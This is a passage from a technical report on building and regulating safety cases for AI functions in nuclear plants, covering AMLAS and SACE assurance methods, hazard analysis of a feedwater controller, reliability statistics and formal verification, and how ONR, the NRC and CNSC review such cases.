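ONR was a little more hopeful in April 2026, reporting "indications" that suitable safety and architectural design approaches may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. This is compatible with Adelard's view, because ONR's optimism is about the design around the model. But ONR also said research had not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

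Regulators, operators and developers reached a similar conclusion in an international exercise on detecting anomalies in live plant data. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they found explainable AI insufficient on its own where the safety implications are high, and still wanted defence in depth and carefully checked data. One option they discussed was using fixed rules or physics models to corroborate the AI's output, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They especially insisted on diverse, redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

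The model needs testing even when the architecture is good. As Adelard notes, a model that is almost never right is not worth installing, even if the plant can tolerate every failure.

### Three ways to argue the case

Adelard proposes three top-level claims that an owner could make about an AI component. A single safety case may include all three, because each can cover different hazards.

**The plant can tolerate the AI's failure.** This claim means that the rest of the system can use a wrong output without creating a hazard, even if nothing detects the error. The owner needs evidence of which outputs the AI can produce, usually from fixed limits around it, and an analysis showing that each output is safe in combination with the others. If the owner claims that the AI cannot affect a safety function at all, the evidence has to show that the AI and that function are independent.

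That independence often fails because of people. Even if a diagnostic tool has no connection to the trip system, its output may change what operators do. A system with no safety role can also add risk by failing often. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can put stress on operators and other plant systems.

**Something else prevents the hazard.** Here the AI's error could be dangerous, but a monitor, another system or an operator stops it in time. The owner has to show that the error is detectable, that the response works, and that there is time for both. Evidence might include timing calculations, simulator trials with licensed crews, and tests that inject wrong commands.

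The usual weakness is an error that looks plausible. The route map rates the risk of deployment by how much a failure could affect safety functions and whether anyone would notice it:

| Can monitors or people detect the failure? | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Low | Medium |
| No | Low | Medium | High |

According to Adelard, owners therefore can't assume that an operator will intervene. The table leaves out how often failures happen, which may be hard to determine for AI systems.

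**The AI removes more risk than it adds.** An owner might accept some remaining hazard from the AI because it prevents a more serious one. The AI could do a task that nobody could do before, perform better than existing equipment, or keep workers away from radiation. The evidence has to compare the AI with realistic alternatives, and the comparison has to include what happens when the AI fails and how people recover.

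This claim often fails because the benefits are common and easy to measure, while the harm is rare. Adelard doubts that AI will outperform an existing solution on every input, and thinks a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to meet the ALARP test if the AI also brings significant new hazards. A robot that spares workers a small radiation dose each week could still increase risk if it sometimes gets stuck and someone has to enter a more dangerous area to retrieve it.

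The argument from tolerance is usually the easiest to check because it does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Owners should use it for as many hazards as they can and rely on prevention for the rest. The argument from overall benefit is still needed for ALARP, but it is a poor substitute for protection against a known hazard.

### AMLAS: assuring the learned model

Researchers at the University of York have developed two methods for organising this work. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned model in six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. The table applies these stages to the earlier example of an AI function that adjusts feedwater flow when a pump gradually loses delivery.

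| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Feedwater example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the model's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the wider system | "Never ask for less water because a pump is failing" |
| Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | "Estimate lost flow to within 0.5 per cent of full flow, even if one flowmeter drifts" |
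| Data | Specifies, collects and checks data, keeping some back for independent testing | Records of normal running, worn pumps, sticking valves and faulty meters |
| Learning | Trains the model and justifies the choices made | A comparison with a simpler model trained on the same data |
| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not used | Pump faults of a kind absent from training |
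| Deployment | Installs the model in the larger system and checks that earlier assumptions still hold | A trial on live data, with the model disconnected from the valves |

The requirements stage matters most. If the team forgets flowmeter drift at that stage, the data and tests may not cover it, so the later stages can all succeed without revealing the omission.

### SACE: assuring the system in its setting

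The other York method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the complete autonomous system and the place where it works. It has eight stages:

1. **Operating context:** define the surroundings, what the system can do, and the situations in which it has to make a decision.
2. **Hazardous scenarios:** work out how each decision could cause harm, especially when the system is wrong about its surroundings.
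3. **Safe operating concept:** write rules of behaviour that prevent those scenarios.
4. **Safety requirements:** turn the rules into requirements for individual parts, including any learned model.
5. **Design:** show that the chosen design meets the requirements.
6. **Hazardous failures:** find and control new hazards that the design itself creates.
7. **Operation out of context:** show what keeps the system safe if conditions leave the range defined at the start.
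8. **Verification:** show that the finished system does what the requirements specify.

A team would normally use AMLAS within SACE, once some of the safety requirements apply to a learned model. For the feedwater function, AMLAS would cover the estimate of lost flow, while SACE would cover the valve, the limiter, the crew and what happens below 70 per cent power.

### The autonomous glovebox

A team from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the engineering company AtkinsRéalis and York tried SACE on a robotic glovebox and gave the results to the 2023 sandbox. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) add an imaginary AI system to a real glovebox with two robot arms. The AI would use cameras to help it find a radioactive sample, then cut, clean and pack it.

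The full list of tasks was too long to analyse, so the team kept four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. For each decision, they compared the real situation with the system's estimate of it. For example, an arm may be carrying an object towards its own mounting frame when the system has wrongly classified the path as clear. If the arm continues, the collision could damage the frame and breach the container. The team therefore required a moving arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

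In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could spread contamination. The resulting requirement was to check the tool before grasping. A conventional analysis of broken parts could miss both scenarios, because every motor and camera might be working.

Mulvana and colleagues found no guidance in SACE on how to confirm that they had considered every relevant environmental condition. They relied on peer review, which is reasonable but depends on the reviewers thinking of any conditions that were missed. The task was also easier in a glovebox than it would be in a power plant, because the glovebox's lighting, pressure and humidity are closely controlled.

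The project was about 40 per cent complete when the team wrote the paper, so the paper does not show that SACE can produce a finished nuclear safety case. The team expected the extra work on AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first. They concluded that SACE has to start before designers choose the hardware, because the findings from SACE may change the design. In November 2024, slides in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Hume, 2024) described the glovebox case as a first of its kind and still in development.

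The team found that fixed, predefined automation could easily replace the AI's decisions in many cases, which bears directly on ALARP. An owner who reviews the hazards of each decision may end up with a much smaller AI function, or none.

### Wrong, late, missing and oscillating commands

The feedwater function needs the same kind of analysis. Analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines what would happen if the controller failed to give a command, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. They should list oscillation as a separate item because of the sensitivity to noise that Adelard warns about.

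The table uses the same limits as before, 5 per cent of full flow either way and 0.1 percentage points a second, with 24 seconds' worth of water above the low-level trip. It covers a pump that suddenly loses 5 per cent of full flow and two errors that can happen with healthy pumps.

| Command | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: cuts the flow by another 5 per cent | The reactor trips after about 4 minutes | Limiter and low-level trip |
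| Wrong: adds 5 per cent with healthy pumps | The steam generators slowly overfill | Limiter and separate high-level protection |
| Late: adds 5 per cent after an operator has already done so | The steam generators slowly overfill | Manual adjustment switches the function off |
| Missing: does nothing | The reactor trips after 8 minutes, as it would without the function | Separate low-flow alarm and low-level trip |
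| Oscillating: swings between its limits with healthy pumps | The valve wears out and the water level rises and falls | A counter that switches the function off after several reversals |

The wrong cut causes a trip sooner during a pump fault than on its own. The shortfall grows from 5 to 10 per cent over 50 seconds, which uses 0.075 × 50 = 3.75 seconds' worth of water. At a 10 per cent shortfall, the remaining 20.25 seconds' worth lasts 20.25 ÷ 0.10 = 202.5 seconds, so the trip comes after about 250 seconds. An analysis of the wrong cut alone gave 505 seconds, twice as long.

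The safety case needs evidence about high water levels as well as low ones. Overfilling is easy to overlook when people are focused on a water shortage, but too much feedwater can carry liquid into the steam pipes. It also cools the reactor's coolant, and in a pressurised water reactor colder, denser coolant usually raises power.

The function could start as late as 455 seconds after the pump loses flow and still make up the shortfall in time to avoid the trip. But an operator may have corrected the flow long before then, which would make the late command wrong.

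Oscillation can pass every check on range and rate. A full swing from one limit to the other and back takes 200 seconds. During the half of each cycle when flow is too low, the steam generators lose 2.5 seconds' worth of water, about a tenth of the margin, and then regain it. The reactor may not trip, but the valve goes through 432 cycles a day. If another controller responds to the same water level, the two could make the swings larger.

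Handing over control is also a command that can go wrong. Mascherona and colleagues used STPA to list ways this can happen, such as a machine requesting help too late or a person taking over before understanding the plant's state. They cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, when staff did not properly complete the transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control and reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. For the feedwater function, the display should confirm who has control, and the function should hold its last safe setting until an operator accepts the handover.

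### A short safety case for the feedwater function

The top claim for the example could be that, between 70 and 100 per cent power, the risk from the plant with the AI function is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This claim rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements:** if the system meets its requirements, the risk is tolerable | Hazard analysis of each kind of command, reviewed by operators and control engineers | Analysts may have missed a wrong command that coincides with another fault |
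| **Protection:** no command can damage the fuel unless the independent protection also fails | Limiter tests, calculations for high and low water levels, and checks of wiring and power supplies | The function and the trip may both depend on level sensors with the same calibration error |
| **Crew:** operators can usually correct a wrong command before a trip | Simulator tests in which licensed crews face plausible errors | Crews expect trouble in a simulator and may be slower on an ordinary night |
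| **Benefit:** the function reduces risk more than any reasonably practicable alternative | The same plant records and simulated pump faults, run through the AI and a conventional controller | The conventional controller may do just as well |
| **Future:** the other claims will remain true | A fixed model, regular checks, and rules for retraining and plant changes | Plant data may change too gradually for anyone to notice |

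The protection claim matters most for preventing an accident. A trip on high coolant pressure can address part of the doubt about sensors, because that pressure rises when the steam generators can no longer remove enough heat. The safety case would then need calculations showing that this trip acts soon enough when the level readings are wrong.

The safety case should not use the crew claim to support the protection claim. If operators miss a wrong command, the reactor should still trip without fuel damage. The simulator tests then support the more modest conclusion that the function will not cause too many trips, and one slow crew does not undermine the whole case.

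The benefit claim is the most likely to fail. Pressurised water reactors already have conventional controllers that adjust the feedwater valves using water level, steam flow and feedwater flow. These controllers can compensate for a slow loss of flow without identifying a pump as the cause. The AI function would have to prevent trips that the conventional controllers could not, and enough of them to outweigh any trips the AI function caused.

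If the comparison shows no such advantage, the owner should leave the valves to the conventional controller and use the model to warn operators that a pump is deteriorating. The safety case would no longer need to cover wrong valve commands from the AI. It would still need simulator tests, because a convincing false warning could lead operators to shut down a healthy pump.

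## How much reliability the evidence can support

The safety case for the feedwater function depends on how likely the protection system is to fail on a demand, and on how often the AI function's own mistakes cause demands. Testers can estimate both, but they need many tests to show that either is very low, and the usual calculation relies on assumptions that often don't hold for learned models.

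### British limits on software claims

Redundant channels do little to protect against software mistakes, because every copy shares them. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, therefore limits the reliability an owner may claim. Without a robust justification, the owner must assume that a computer-based system fails on about 3 demands in 10. With such a justification, the owner may claim at best 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single system.

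| Class of system | Usual claim | Best claim with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important to safety) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

For equipment that works continuously, the same figures apply to dangerous failures per year.

Owners can't avoid these limits by combining small claims. If a limiter, a monitor and a fallback controller each fail one time in ten and all belong to the ordinary control equipment, ONR expects the owner to claim no better than about 1 in 10 for the whole set, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that comes from multiplying the three figures.

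The justification has two "legs". The first is production excellence, where the owner shows that the developers followed recognised standards, managed quality and tested every function. The second is independent confidence-building, where a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably using different methods. For a class 1 system, this examination includes analysing the source code. ONR also wants a long trial of the complete system on site before active commissioning, and gives 12 months as an example for a reactor safety system. If the independent team finds many faults, correcting them is not enough, because they cast doubt on how the developers built the rest of the system.

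Both legs are harder to establish for a learned model. A neural network's source code mostly multiplies and adds, and the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for the regulator, asks how anyone could check a specification that exists only in the training data. It also finds the guidance unclear on whether the independent team should assess the whole system afresh or concentrate on the weak points in the developers' case. The second option seems more useful for a learned model. The team could build its own simulator and look for anomalies missing from the training data.

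### Counting tests without a failure

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, in which testers give the system many randomly chosen demands and count the failures. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out such a system with confidence C, testers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

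For a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence, n = −4.605 ÷ −0.0010005, or about 4,600.

| Claimed chance of failure | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR wants 95 to 99 per cent confidence for safety claims but accepts 50 per cent for the best estimates in probabilistic analyses. Here, 99 per cent confidence means that a system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing all 46,050 tests. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 99 per cent probability of being good enough.

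If each test took ten minutes, 46,050 of them would take 320 days of continuous testing, though testers can shorten this by running simulations faster or several at once. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands, ten times better than the claim, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 46,050 tests and so failing the programme. After a failure, the developers have to correct the fault and test the new version, which for a learned model usually means retraining it and starting the count again.

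### What the count assumes

The formula works only if the tests resemble real demands and include each kind in the right proportion. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 easy demands and 1 in 20 hard ones. It fails about once in 2,000 demands if 1 per cent of them are hard, but the same model fails about once in 400 if 5 per cent are. Nobody knows the true proportions for rare anomalies. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for learned components in vehicles, estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, so reviewers can at least see which situations the overall figure depends on.

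The tests also have to be independent. Suppose testers simulate 4,605 different faults, with ten small variations of each. If the model always handles all ten variations in the same way, 46,050 passes count as only 4,605, and the claim weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor who can justify only weak beliefs about independence can even become less confident as passes accumulate. This is because a very long run of successes may mean that the system's successes and failures come in long runs, and that testers have not yet reached a run of failures.

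ONR requires every test to start with the system in an identical state. A detector that looks at the last 20 seconds of data carries information from one moment to the next, so testers have to clear its memory between tests, which doesn't happen in service. Testers also need to know the right answer to each test, which is hard when experts disagree about the anomaly.

Statistical testing of this kind applies only to systems that act only on demand. It suits a trip, but the feedwater function adjusts the flow continuously, so testers have to count its failures per year of operation.

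### What a prior can add

Bayesian inference lets assessors combine test results with what they believed beforehand, called the prior. Usually they can justify only part of a prior, such as "we are 70 per cent sure that this software never fails". In conservative Bayesian inference, they use whichever prior gives the most pessimistic reliability estimate while still fitting the stated belief.

Suppose assessors have confidence θ that a system never fails and can justify nothing else. The worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a failure rate just above the claimed limit, p, because that kind of unacceptable system is the hardest to catch. After n passes, the probability that the system meets the claim is at least

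θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

It might be reasonable to believe that simple trip logic never fails. A learned model almost certainly makes some mistakes, so a more realistic belief is that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The table gives the number of passes needed for 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

| Confidence before testing | Tests if the belief is "never fails" | Tests if the belief is "fails at most once in 100,000" |
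|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 45,900 | 51,100 |
| 70 per cent | 37,500 | 41,600 |
| 90 per cent | 24,000 | 26,600 |

Even 90 per cent confidence only roughly halves the testing needed, and someone has to justify that confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists kinds of evidence that might justify it, including successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. For a new learned model, all of these kinds of evidence are weak.

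The worst prior also depends on the claim. Suppose assessors are 70 per cent sure that software never fails, it passes 46,000 tests, and they want to know its chance of handling the next 46,000 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad's approach assigns the remaining 30 per cent to a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000 demands, which is low enough that the software could pass the tests but high enough that it could fail later. This gives a worst-case chance of 91 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about one claim can be optimistic about another.

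Evidence from another setting can raise confidence only up to a point. In an example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and calculates confidence that it meets a looser requirement of 1 in 1,000. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, that confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 earlier scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9 per cent, where it levels off because the assessors' starting beliefs limit how high it can go. Similarly, beyond some point, more simulator tests of a reactor function would not make up for doubt about how closely the simulator matches the plant.

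Owners can also gather evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that limits the risk of early deployment while a record of failure-free operation builds up. A plant might start the feedwater function with a limit of 1 per cent of full flow instead of 5.

### Eight fixed tests for a learned controller

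Instead of thousands of random tests, developers can choose a few hard ones and set the pass marks in advance. Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, tried this with a reinforcement-learning controller. It moves the steam valve of a turbine at a simulated 600-megawatt plant so that output follows the grid's needs. It faced eight ten-minute scenarios, once each, including a sudden rise in demand for electricity, noisy sensors, and several disturbances at once. In every scenario a controller had to:

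- spend no time outside the limits on fuel temperature, turbine speed and grid frequency
- keep a score for the severity of the disturbance at or below 1
- score at least 0.90 for following the load
- keep turbine overspeed to 5 per cent or less

Its average overall score also had to reach 0.90, and its choice of actions could be neither too rigid nor too erratic. A single failure anywhere disqualified it. The learned controller passed, while two conventional controllers failed in some of the most severe scenarios.

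Anyone with the files can repeat the framework's tests exactly, and the conventional controllers were tuned carefully, which allows the kind of comparison ALARP requires. But the researchers wanted evidence "beyond any statistical doubt", and repeating a test exactly only removes doubt about that test. Eight passes would be weak evidence even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample, as with the eight simulator crews earlier. The scenarios were not random, and the controller had trained on most of the same types of disturbance.

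The simulator is a bigger problem. Ibrahim and Lim set the effect of temperature on the chain reaction to zero. In their published equations, the valve doesn't affect reactor power or fuel temperature, so meeting the fuel limit doesn't show that the controller protects the fuel. The frequency limit was 49 hertz, which would suit a 50-hertz grid, but the simulated grid ran at 60 hertz. In supplementary runs, the median lowest frequency was just under 59 hertz for all three controllers, so each would have broken a 59-hertz limit in at least half of those runs.

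Those supplementary runs also weaken the main result. At 80 per cent power, the learned controller's average overall score was about 0.78, below the pass mark of 0.90, yet the paper reports a pass at both power levels. The researchers plan to add temperature feedback, real control hardware, stuck valves, failed sensors and formal proofs. Until they do, the framework is more useful as a template for repeatable tests than as evidence that this controller is safe.

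### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range instead of a sample. A program tries to prove that a property holds for the whole range or to find an input that breaks it. For the feedwater function, one property might be that the model never outputs a request for less water when the measured flow is too low and the steam generator level is falling.

Many verifiers work out the range of values that each artificial neuron can produce, then carry those ranges through the network. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

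output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because only one term can be above zero at a time. A verifier can prove this by checking two cases, a ≥ b and a < b. Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could give about 10⁹⁰ of them. Practical tools succeed by ruling out most cases early.

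In 2017, a Stanford team used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Since then, an annual competition for verifiers has included an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Proofs about networks that large cover far less. They typically establish that tiny changes to one particular image don't change its label. If a network for a plant function has a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons, it is small enough for engineers to attempt proofs across its whole operating envelope.

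A proof can cover only properties that someone can state precisely, which excludes "recognise a deteriorating pump". A proof about the network also doesn't show that the sensors are right or that the plant stays safe after the network issues a command. To prove that the plant stays safe, engineers have to include a model of it, and the proof then depends on that model. They should also consider whether a behaviour monitor could do the same job. If a few lines of conventional software can block every reduction in flow while the level is falling, the owner may not need to prove that the network never commands one.

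### When the AI adds demands

An AI function can prevent some demands on the protection system and cause others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that pump failures cause D = 0.2 demands a year, the AI averts a fraction e = 0.8 of them, and its wrong commands add a = 0.5 a year. The protection system fails on a fraction q = 0.0001 of demands. The yearly rate of unprotected events, meaning demands on which the protection fails, is

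[D × (1 − e) + a] × q

Without the AI, unprotected events occur at a rate of 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. The AI prevents four out of five pump-related demands, cutting them from 0.2 to 0.04 a year, but it adds 0.5 other demands a year, which brings the total to 0.54. Unprotected events then occur at a rate of 0.54 × 0.0001 = 0.000054 a year, or once in about 18,500 years, which is 2.7 times as often as without the AI.

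| Demands added by the AI each year | Total demands each year | Unprotected events each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.000054 |

The AI breaks even when a = D × e = 0.16, however reliable the protection system is. Adelard likewise warns that extra spurious trips may cancel the benefit of detecting faults earlier.

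Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the AI adds fewer than 0.16 demands a year would take about 29 years of operation without a single added demand. If wrong commands occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. For λ = 0.16, that chance falls to 1 per cent when T is 4.605 ÷ 0.16, or about 29 years. Ten plants could collect that experience in three years if their equipment and operating conditions were similar enough. But even a function that added only 0.05 demands a year would have about a 76 per cent chance of causing at least one in 29 years of operation.

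A claim of 0.16 a year is also below 0.3 dangerous failures a year, the level at which ONR tells inspectors to consider asking for the two-legged justification of a control system. So an owner could need that justification just to show that the AI does no harm overall.

### Shared causes

Multiplying the demand rate by 0.0001 assumes that the cause of the demand does not affect the protection system. If 1 in 100 of the AI's wrong commands came from a calibration error in level sensors that the trip also uses, and the same error stopped the trip from working, those commands alone would cause 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 unprotected events a year. That is one every 200 years instead of one every 18,500. Even if only 1 wrong command in 10,000 had this cause, the total rate would be nearly double the original estimate.

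Voting between several learned detectors has the same weakness. ONR's 2021 study gives the example of five independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of objects. A majority vote detects 99.1 per cent and misses about 0.9 per cent. If a fifth of each sensor's misses come from one shared cause, such as a type of object absent from all their training data, the vote misses about 2.5 per cent, nearly three times as many.

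The protection at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was required to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. A primary system that failed once in 1,000 demands and a secondary one that failed once in 10,000 would together meet that target, but only if they failed independently. The justification for multiplying the two figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their claims. When a plant needs protection that fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the regulator currently expects a simple hardware backup, though it allows exceptions case by case.

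The AI can also change the kinds of demand that the protection system faces. If testers established the figure of 1 in 10,000 mainly with water shortages, it may not hold when the AI sometimes overfills the steam generators. The testers would have to add overfilling events to the tests in realistic proportions.

The trip on high coolant pressure mentioned earlier would reduce the number of unprotected events. If it works in 99 of 100 cases where the level sensors are wrong, the 0.005 unprotected events a year fall to 0.00005, and the plant's total falls to about 0.0001. That is 50 times lower than without the pressure trip, but still about five times higher than with no AI function.

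## How regulators review the case

An AI function's safety case goes through several reviews before the function can control equipment such as valves. The first reviewers usually work for the plant's owner, and the regulator then decides how closely to examine the case. British and American regulators work under different kinds of law, and neither has yet published rules specifically for AI that acts on a reactor.

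### Who reviews what

In Britain, the site licence requires the owner to classify every proposed plant change by how much harm it could do if designed or carried out badly. Specialists who did not write the safety case assess it, and a nuclear safety committee with some outside members advises on the most serious changes. ONR samples the most important cases, concentrating on the parts the argument depends on most, and can stop the owner from starting work until it agrees.

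If a contractor built the model, the owner has to understand it well enough to judge it, which British regulators call being an intelligent customer. In its April 2026 report, ONR found that few people in the nuclear sector have the necessary skills. It also warned that intellectual property could hinder owners from getting evidence from suppliers about their models and training data. The owner remains accountable, so an inspector cannot accept a supplier's refusal as an excuse for missing evidence.

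American owners first work out whether they need the NRC's permission. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets them change a plant without a licence amendment if the change passes eight tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, and it must not make a new type of accident possible.

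The feedwater function from the earlier sections would probably pass the test on new types of accident, because safety analyses already cover both too little and too much feedwater. It would have more difficulty with the frequency test, because in the illustrative calculation it raised demands on the protection system from 0.2 to 0.54 a year, which is far more than a minimal increase. An owner without such a figure would also have difficulty. For less important digital systems, the NRC accepts a qualitative argument based on the design, the quality of its development and experience with it elsewhere, but a new learned model has hardly any experience to cite.

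If the change fails any of the tests, the owner applies for an amendment. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then send the owner questions and write a safety evaluation. People whose interests the change affects can request a hearing.

### Darlington's shutdown software

The best-known case of software delaying a reactor is at the Darlington plant in Ontario, Canada, which used computers for the trip logic in both of its shutdown systems. In the late 1980s, with the first reactor nearly ready, the regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was not satisfied that the programs were correct. The main difficulty was that reviewers could not tell from the documents whether the code met its requirements, rather than any known fault.

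On the advice of the software engineer David Parnas, one team wrote the requirements as tables. A separate team used the code to write tables of what each piece of the program did, and others compared the two sets. The regulator eventually licensed the plant, on condition that the owner later replace the software with a version easier to review and change.

Reviewers could use the same method today on a limiter, a runtime monitor or a trip. They couldn't use it on a neural network, because there is no complete table of requirements to compare with the network's behaviour. An application that depends on the network being correct would therefore stall at the same point as Darlington's, and this method couldn't resolve it.

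### Goals and rules

British safety law mostly sets out what an owner must achieve and leaves the method open, while American regulations more often prescribe the method. At plants licensed under the older American rules, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and only licensed operators may manipulate them. Using other equipment that could affect reactor power requires an operator's knowledge and consent. A site with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift while the reactor is running. A British owner must justify its own staffing, and ONR judges whether it is enough.

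ONR, judging its own system, concluded from its 2026 trials that the goal-setting approach accommodates new technology better than a rules-based one, whose legislation and standards take time to mature. But inspectors usually decide whether an owner has met a goal by comparing the proposal with established good practice. ONR acknowledges that good practice for AI is still emerging and that neither extensive use nor regulatory scrutiny has yet validated it. An owner may therefore be free to propose an AI function without knowing what evidence would be enough.

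The two systems are also more alike than their labels suggest. ONR's inspectors use numerical criteria, such as the 30-minute rule and the limits on software reliability, and depart from them only for good reason. The NRC grants alternatives to its rules when the evidence supports them. In 2021 it accepted a three-person crew for a control room running up to 12 small NuScale reactors, well below the staffing its standard rules would require.

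### The joint paper by three regulators

The September 2024 joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC is the closest thing to a common position. The regulators combine the two measures described earlier, seriousness of failure and degree of autonomy, into four regions. On autonomy, they separate AI that helps a person decide from AI that decides under supervision or alone.

| Region | If the AI fails | Who decides | What the regulators look for |
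|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no effect on safety or security | A person, with AI help | Possibly more flexibility |
| 2 | Little or no effect | The AI | Upkeep of the model and control of changes, since people have less time to step in |
| 3 | Could be significant | A person, with AI help | Thorough checking of each output before anyone uses it |
| 4 | Could be significant | The AI | An AI that works, or sturdier equipment that deals with its failures |

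The regulators do not say how to quantify the risk, and the boundary between "minimal" and "significant" is open to argument. For example, if the independent trip always works, the worst the feedwater function can do is shut the reactor down, which suggests region 2. But the function belongs in region 4 if a miscalibrated level sensor can make it act wrongly and also keep the trip from detecting the problem. Owners have an interest in the lower classification, so reviewers should ask for the reasoning both with and without credit for the protection system.

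For an AI aid in a control room, the regulators would expect the owner to identify the closest existing standards, find where they don't fit, and explain how it will cover the gaps. They think standards written for AI in nuclear plants are unlikely to be ready soon. They also doubt that testing alone could give any significant assurance for most AI systems.

The paper has no legal force, and its disclaimer states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three regulators. A developer can use it to anticipate regulators' questions, but cannot cite it as proof that those questions have been answered. Approval in one country does not bind the regulators in the other two, though all three intend to harmonise their approaches where they can.

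### ONR's 2026 sandbox

ONR's second sandbox ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. The regulators and four nuclear companies held online sessions and day-long meetings on two uses of AI, using a mock assurance case much like the 2023 one. Both uses involved supervised learning on images, and neither controlled a reactor.

In the weld-inspection proposal, one model sorts radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another decides which defects need action. A radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the others. The target is the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula in the previous section, 29 detections in a row would be enough to meet this target, while a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands would need about 30,000 successes in a row.

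Re-examining a sample of the cleared films catches few of the defects the models miss. If the models miss 100 of 1,000 actionable defects and the radiographer re-examines one cleared film in 20, even a perfect radiographer will find only about five of the missed defects. Sampling is better for detecting whether the models have got worse. The developers also trained and tested the models without any images of sound welds, so the tests can't show how often the system would reject one.

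The waste proposal had two parts. In the first, a model uses video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is and recommends how full operators should make a storage container. The provisional target is to characterise at least two out of three drops correctly. In the second, a model visually identifies particular items of waste, which people do now, and a conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of those items. The manual process has sent no waste to the wrong category, while the model currently detects about 80 per cent of the items. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector checks the items the model identifies, so an item the model misses could get past both checks.

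The estimated savings help to explain the interest. They are about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new plant and more than £400 million for waste sorting across Britain's decommissioning sites.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position. It does not establish whether any finished system would meet the requirements. A separate team would assess a real application.

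Several findings apply equally to reactor control:

- Reviewers need people who understand both AI and the plant, because neither kind of expert alone can trace a model's error to its consequences.
- An owner who moves a model to a new job has to reassess the safety case, although lessons from the old job may speed that up.
- Controls should be strict at first and loosen only as experience shows that they are unnecessary, which designers have to allow for from the start.
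- The balance between false alarms and missed events belongs in the requirements, because it decides what kind of mistake the system will make.

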